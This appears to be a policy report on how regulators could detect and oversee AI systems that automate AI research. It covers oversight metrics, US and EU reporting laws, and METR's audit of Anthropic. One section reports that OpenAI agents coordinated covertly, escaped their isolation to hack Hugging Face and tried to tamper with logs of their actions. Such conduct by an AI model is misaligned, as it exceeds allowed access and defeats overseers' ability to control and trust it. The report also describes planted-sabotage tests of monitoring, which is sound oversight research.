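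Comparing models with people is also becoming less useful. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The remaining differences are in work that is hard to score, and models are improving there too. An evaluator could rely more on real research projects, but would then need access to the company and people qualified to judge the results.

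### Oversight: whether people can still check the work

The other measurements could show the loop getting stronger, but not whether anyone still controlled it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. AI can widen this gap by producing more work or more serious errors, or narrow it by helping people check the work.

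An obvious measure is the share of AI-made changes that a person reviews before the company uses them. But a review can be anything from an hour of careful reading to a glance. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code. The company found in retrospect that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. That is useful, but it would have missed the rest, so companies should report AI reviews separately from human ones, along with how long the human ones take.

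Other oversight figures can improve for bad reasons. Anthropic's staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often for a year. Claude has got better, but people might also have stopped checking its work closely. A company might also report fewer cases of AI sabotaging research because it had weakened its monitoring or narrowed its definition of sabotage.

Two of the proposed metrics would help to tell these explanations apart. The first would record which defects people found in a random sample of AI's work, how serious they were and how long they took to find. Serious defects found months later would show that reviews were failing. The second metric can give an answer sooner, within days. Testers would instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment or insert a hidden flaw into code, and count how often the company's normal checks caught it. The tests would have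 to run in a realistic copy of the company's systems, and different testers should design them so that the company couldn't prepare for one known set of tricks.

Companies could also list what AI may do without human approval, such as changing important code or starting a training run. A regulator would easily notice a new permission, but staff might grant exceptions or approve every request automatically, so the list would need checking against records of what AI actually did.

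*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks what value of any such metric would indicate too much risk, and notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published figures would trigger limits. For now, a change in a metric is easier to interpret than its level. If checkers caught 90% of planted flaws last quarter and 60% this quarter, something has gone wrong, even if nobody knows the safe rate.

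### A minimum set of indicators

A regulator could start with five indicators. Companies should already have most of the data for the first and third, while the others require new tests or outside graders. Rivals could learn a lot from the spending figures, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reporting them confidentially to government, perhaps with only industry totals made public. Every company would have to use the same definitions and include the models it deploys internally, since those do the research.

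| Indicator | Sign that the loop is closing | Protection against gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | AI labour's share rises quickly | Auditors match the totals to accounts and chip use |
| Share of work that people still lead or correct, by type of research activity | People's share shrinks even in choosing problems and judging results | Outsiders grade a random sample |
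| Compute needed for a fixed test score, at several sizes of training run | It halves faster, and growth in staff and compute can't explain why | The regulator chooses the sizes and keeps the tests secret |
| Time horizon of the best internal model | It doubles faster | Outsiders test the model on unseen tasks |
| Share of planted flaws that normal checks catch | It falls as AI does more of the work | Outsiders plant the flaws without warning |

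## Requiring companies to report: laws in force and bills proposed

The main frontier AI laws, in California, New York and the European Union, do not require companies to report any of those five indicators. They mostly cover how companies manage catastrophic risk, and many of the duties begin only when a company releases a model. If a company automated its own research with its best model and never released that model, it might have to send officials a confidential risk summary every three months, or it might not have to report anything, depending on its revenue and location. Either way, it would not have to disclose that its research had sped up.

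### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. A large developer must:

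- Publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. It must follow this framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days.
- Publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses itself.
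- Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and a far smaller share for the leading ones.

If the imaginary company earned more than $500 million a year from older models, it would have to publish a framework and send California its risk summaries. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The company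 could double the speed of its research, decide in good faith that this didn't raise the risk of such an incident, and leave the acceleration out of its summary.

If the company had no products and lived on investors' money, it would have far fewer obligations. It wouldn't have to publish a framework or send any summaries. It also wouldn't have to publish a transparency report, because that is required only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

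The compute threshold could also become a loophole as software improves. If training efficiency triples in a year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train now will take 10^26 a year later. After the nine doublings in the 17-month example, a company could stay just below the threshold and still train a model that would have taken about 500 times as much compute before them. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to act on them.

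Employees might reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids companies to punish covered employees for telling the Attorney General or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation. But an ordinary researcher alarmed by how fast the work was accelerating would probably have no protection, because acceleration isn't illegal.

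### The incident that nobody had to report

An incident in July 2026 tested SB 53. OpenAI had given about 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

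OpenAI disclosed the hack, but SB 53 didn't require it to. California officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which sounds close to what happened. But the deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Those conditions are open to interpretation, and the company is the first to judge whether they are met. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, which the governor vetoed. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

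The state still had other powers. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena seeks more information about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Officials can get much more out of a company with a subpoena than from a routine summary, but they need a reason to issue one. A break-in at another company gives them a reason, but they would not have one if the time between a company's models were steadily falling and only its own staff knew.

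### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, the same definition of catastrophic risk and nearly the same duties.

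The differences mostly favour the regulator. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, instead of 15 days. A company needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set its own schedule. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, the act has no whistleblower section.

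New York will also require large developers to register. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, they must file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and a contact person. They must renew it every two years and share the cost of the office that administers the law. A large company that develops or runs frontier models in New York would therefore have to identify itself even if it released nothing. The act doesn't apply to models that a company develops and runs entirely outside the state.

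The rulemaking provision is probably the most useful one for detecting an intelligence explosion. It lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use this power to ask for figures on automated research without a new law.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

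### The European code and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the provider's revenue. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

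The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other means. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each model before they put it on the market. They have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. Serious cybersecurity breaches are included, with a five-day deadline, so the code would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face hack if it applied to the model involved. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when identifying systemic risks. This addresses self-improvement more directly than anything in the American state laws, though the code doesn't require a company to report how much research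 it has automated.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Since that month, EU whistleblower law has also protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act, including those outside safety roles.

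Despite its lower threshold and larger fines, the AI Act might not apply to the imaginary company. Its duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. A recital, which guides interpretation, excludes a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Article 2 also exempts models made and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a model reaches the market.

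*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines whether the act could cover internal use. The act might do so in several ways. For instance, its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU. The exemption for scientific research is a serious obstacle, especially here, because automated AI research is the internal use most likely to qualify for it. Even a broad reading of the act would do little about a company that did all of its automated AI research in California. If that company also sold older models in Europe, the Commission could ask about those models, but its authority over an unreleased successor would be doubtful.

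| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
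| Whistleblower protection | Mainly safety staff | None in the act | Workers in general |
| Large company that automates research and releases nothing | Framework and confidential risk summaries | The same, plus registration, if it works in New York | Disputed, possibly nothing |

### Why internal use slips through

*Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in the American and European rules. The first is unclear scope, which the European dispute illustrates. Lawmakers often define a law's scope by an event such as deployment or sale and leave courts to decide whether a company's own use counts.

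Their second gap is that companies assess a model at one moment, although internal systems keep changing. A regulator can tie a report to the release date of a public model. Inside a company, however, staff might give the same model better tools, more chips and permission to start training runs, all within a week. Its effect on research could grow a great deal without any new version to report. California's quarterly summaries partly address this, though a regulator would want more frequent reports even at today's pace of change.

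The third is that regulators know much less than the companies do and depend on them for nearly everything they learn. Customers, journalists and independent researchers can catch a false claim about a public model by testing it, but nobody outside the company can test an internal one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an official would need evidence beyond the company's own statement to recognise a false one.

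The US federal government came close to filling some of these gaps. In January 2024, it used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct industry for national defence, to collect information privately from frontier developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

### Making the indicators mandatory

Chan and colleagues think policymakers should consider requiring companies to report standardised indicators of automated research to governments and outside auditors. Companies would also report how they decide to expand the internal use of automated researchers, where those systems influence high-stakes decisions, and what goes wrong. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose models are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold. Research ability would be a better test than revenue or training compute, since it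 would cover a secretive start-up and keep working as training became cheaper. But someone would have to test unreleased models before anyone knew which rules applied.

A plan from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, takes a softer approach. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, wrote it after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to develop ways to pace automated AI research. Its 23 recommendations are meant to be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish a long list of information, including:

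- how well internal models do on long and messy tasks, and how far ahead of public models they are
- how often people review or correct AI's work on each kind of task
- how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people
- how much of their progress comes from training, data, algorithms and other sources.

However, they oppose legally requiring companies to publish any of this. They would use legal mandates only for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and documents describing how models should behave. They hope that employees and industry groups will bring back the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3.

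Relying on voluntary publication to detect an intelligence explosion seems too optimistic. Companies already publish some of the relevant figures voluntarily, but in forms that outsiders can't compare. A company can also stop publishing when the figures become embarrassing or valuable to rivals, which is likely to be when research starts to accelerate. Voluntary publication could still teach outsiders a lot about automated research in general, but a regulator who has to notice when one company pulls ahead needs figures that the company can't withhold.

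The plan by Fist and colleagues is stronger on who would read the reports. It calls for giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main office for evaluating AI, a budget of at least $84 million a year, which would pay for 184 staff. It gives even higher priority to CAISI's independence and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and it would let CAISI place staff inside the companies. A reporting law without such an office could make matters worse, because companies could truthfully say they had informed the government even if nobody there understood the reports.

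### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would bring much of the state model to the federal level. According to Fist and colleagues, that version would require a developer to explain in its public framework how it reviews risk before using a model internally. The developer would also have to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Like the state laws, these provisions require reporting on risk but don't specify any measure of how fast research is going.

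The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 comes closer. It would require companies to report on an internal model that has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI, but only if the model has shown this "when unprompted". Automated research normally starts with a person asking an AI system to do it, so a company could argue that its most important systems didn't qualify. Without those two words, the clause would cover the imaginary company directly. A third bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025, would protect staff who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of the law or dangers to public safety.

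Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two stronger proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but that alone wouldn't help with a model that a company never released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, so officials wouldn't have to rely on written reports. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the entire period in the 17-month example.

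Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress, partly because evaluators wouldn't need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording imprecise and said it would rewrite it. A federal law that displaced the state laws without its own rule on internal use could end the only regular reports that American officials now receive about unreleased models.

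California may be the first to act. On 7 December, legislators there introduced two bills. AB 1 would build on SB 53, and SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses both in *RTFB* and thinks AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models.

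### The case for light disclosure

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in its February 2026 post *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that governments should not yet set fixed safety standards for automated AI research. Ball thinks officials don't know enough to improve on what the companies already do, and could easily make safety worse. Ball also expects more advanced AI to change which safeguards are possible and desirable, so a standard written now might soon be obsolete. Ball therefore prefers laws like SB 53, which leave the safeguards to the companies but make them disclose what they are doing.

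Ball doesn't think disclosure is enough, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes a way to check that companies follow their own frameworks. He compares this to a law that would make Walmart publish its accounts without having them audited. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February, a campaign group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. The two sides argued online because no trusted body could settle the matter. Early drafts of both state laws required audits but didn't settle who would do them or how auditors would stay independent. Ball proposes that private organisations verify the companies' claims under federal oversight, or that insurers require verification as a condition of cover.

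According to the author notes in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), Ball had declared a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, which might benefit from that arrangement, and has since joined OpenAI. His argument is still persuasive about fixed safeguards, since a bad one could lock in the wrong practice across the industry, but it is much weaker against fixed measurements. If a regulator asks for a breakdown of research spending that turns out not to be useful, companies have only done some unnecessary accounting. Ball even wants verification bodies to send the government tailored reports on the effects of automated research, so his disagreement with Chan and colleagues is mostly about who should design the reports.

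### Trade secrets, cost and empty reports

Detailed reports could reveal trade secrets, so the state laws let companies redact these from published documents. Companies must describe and justify what they remove, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Reports on internal use go only to officials and are exempt from public records laws. Fist and colleagues also think companies exaggerate the danger, since most frontier developers in America and China probably already know the general technical facts. That is plausible for broad trends, but much less so for one company's budget or its latest training method, and developers would keep some breakthroughs private. Confidential reporting avoids most of the problem, but outsiders can't check whether officials understood the reports or acted on them.

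Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that matter most. Ball puts auditors' fees at less than 0.1% of revenue for the average public company, which would be under $500,000 for a developer at the $500 million threshold. AI audits could cost more, because auditors would have to test models as well as check accounts. Small companies could find such audits hard to afford, and Ball worries that the expense might keep new competitors out. The revenue threshold prevents this by exempting companies with low revenue, but it also exempts a start-up with an automated lab and no sales. A better rule might exempt small companies from the expensive duties and still require any developer above the compute threshold to report a few basic figures.

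The hardest problem is that a company can obey a reporting law without disclosing much. SB 53's basic transparency report requires the company's website, the model's release date and the languages it supports. The more serious duties give companies good reason to be vague, because a company chooses what its safety framework contains but faces a penalty for breaking it. New York's act requires companies to describe their approach "in detail", which may help if officials are willing to reject a vague document. Ziosi lists the level of detail in these frameworks and how officials should sort through incident reports among the choices California still has to make in carrying out its law.

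Companies can be vague more easily when they describe a process than when they report a number. A company asked how it manages the risk of automated research can reply with several pages about its committees. If officials ask what share of its research budget went to AI labour last month, it has to give a figure, leave it out or lie, and an auditor could catch the last two. Officials would need to define the figures precisely and replace any that stopped being informative, as has already happened with the share of code written by AI. New York's office could start requiring such figures in January 2027 through its rulemaking power, but only from developers that do some of their work in the state.

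## Checking a company's claims from inside: METR at Anthropic

An auditor can catch a false figure only by comparing it with the records behind it. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, in the fullest outside check so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to take much of this on trust.

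### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

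One of the most useful items was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this date puts a model the company never released on the same timeline as its public ones. Anyone going by release dates would miss such a model, even if it had already helped to build its successor.

Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but could still decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, and the public still has no independent assessment of that split.

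METR took no payment apart from the free tokens. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can judge the conflict for themselves.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and to say whether METR's findings depended heavily on it. METR also kept control of its methods and conclusions.

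### How much faster the models were improving

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include or its assumption about how difficulty varies across the test tasks. Different assumptions about difficulty produced the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration to explain.

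The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Its models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

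Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could have attributed the faster progress to a single jump when the Mythos models arrived. Inside access to newer, unreleased models made that explanation less likely, because they suggested a lasting change. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

METR based its overall judgement on more than this index. Most of the team, though not all, thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. AP (2026) left out these qualifications in its one-sentence summary, which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a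 year earlier.

### Where the 80% comes from

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain.

METR's published reasoning works partly by elimination. Training compute hadn't started growing faster, so METR was confident that it hadn't caused the speedup. Factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when progress first sped up, but METR thought AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The 80% figure therefore applies to October 2026, not to the whole year's gains. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for thinking AI had become the main cause were redacted. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the project and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

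Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made their own work. The average in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

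A 12-fold gain for individual researchers could still be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra's rough calculation goes like this:

1. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold.
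3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

The calculated tenfold figure is close to what staff reported, but the match is weak confirmation. The calculation starts from METR's estimate of a doubling and depends on rough assumptions about how labour and compute combine. The staff polls have the usual problems of self-reported gains.

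There is also a good argument that 80% is too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and compute stays fixed, software progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast, and the extra compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

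METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli's argument is partly about what Anthropic would have wanted to do, so it doesn't establish how much research compute the company added. Anthropic's accounts could show the amount. This matters because a software-driven intelligence explosion couldn't rely on extra chips. If half of the acceleration came from extra chips, the feedback loop is considerably weaker than METR's figure suggests.

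Forecasters have already relied heavily on the 80%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, and they name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. If AI's share were 50%, the speed-up would be only about 1.4-fold. It seems unwise to change a forecast this much because of a guess whose basis outsiders can't examine, although METR's staff had seen far more than the forecasters had.

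### Two versions of "not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared Anthropic's public claims with what the company had written privately. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

- The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
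- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

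The public statement wasn't false, since Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, so a law against false statements probably wouldn't have caught the problem. But anyone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was safely below its threshold, while its staff thought the company might already have crossed it. A reporting rule could prevent this by requiring companies to publish their estimate and its range whenever they claim to be below a limit.

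In its review of the August report, METR called it plausible that the July models had already crossed this threshold. Based on the public assessment, Cotra thinks the threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's more cautious wording is easier to defend. Its assessment compares recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, the ratio would be lower. The threshold also covers overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Even without these differences, the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of 2, so the published index couldn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.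 Deciding what a company should have to do in such a case is part of setting the limit rather than auditing it.

### The survey behind the February report

METR had found a similar problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report with less access. Anthropic had concluded, mainly from its survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

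METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, however, that five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic then messaged those five, but not the others, to ask what they had meant. It found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered directly, and Anthropic counted this person as a no. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

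The wording of the survey was also a problem. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answer as one who thought it was impossible. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. One heading was about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1%.

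METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on its own tests and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. This matters for unreleased models, which have no public use to make up for a weak internal argument.

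METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress might already be dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. METR suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which might give earlier warning. By the August report, Anthropic had changed its threshold, and its policy referred to the speed of progress.

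In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk was low but found that the public version left out important doubts. In May it could only criticise the evidence Anthropic had chosen and ask for more, but in November it could analyse internal data itself, which is much more useful for judging whether the self-improvement loop is getting stronger.

### Evidence that could help rivals

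Anthropic withheld the evidence most useful for that purpose. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld items include key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders could previously only guess about this. They now have METR's conclusion but not its analysis of the bottlenecks, so they cannot check whether METR underestimated, for example, the need for large experiments. METR saw the redacted evidence but was still unsure, and noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

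Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, defended them publicly. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that METR's work would be harder for outsiders to verify, but said the withheld details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

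The concern about rivals is reasonable. If Anthropic explained which bottleneck it had just overcome and how, other companies might overcome it sooner, and a publication meant to warn about an intelligence explosion could bring one closer. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and the company alone decides what to withhold, so it has reason to redact too much. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to limit its objections.

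Some of the withheld information is more dangerous than the rest. A rival could learn what to do from a description of a new training method, but from a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency it would mostly learn how far behind it is. A company could publish the growth rate, perhaps rounded or a few months late, without describing the method. Outsiders could then check more of METR's argument, though the conflict would remain because even a growth rate could make a rival hurry. Whether sharing methods would speed up rivals is a separate question.

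Someone other than the company could also decide what to redact. A regulator could receive the full assessment, hear both sides and approve only redactions that protect methods. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the whole document and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted assessment to none. That is fair for a voluntary arrangement, since Anthropic could have refused to let METR in, but with a legal right of access, outsiders would not have to accept redactions to get an assessment.

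### How much access an auditor needs

METR's work at Anthropic during 2026 shows how much the terms of such reviews can vary:

| METR's review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| February risk report (May) | Private documents and written answers to questions | Could redact it or veto publication |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could edit it, with METR approving the final version |
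| Misalignment section of the August report (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact it or veto publication |
| Acceleration at Anthropic (November) | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information |

Anthropic made no redactions in the May or October review, so its veto power did no visible harm. But a veto matters most when the findings are bad, and readers would never learn about a review that a company blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to the terms of the October review before Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators, and expected future terms to be different.

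A full audit of automated research would need both company records, which show how the company uses a model, and independent tests, which show whether the company's scores are right. In September, METR could test a new model but saw relatively few records. In November, it saw far more records but couldn't test the unreleased models.

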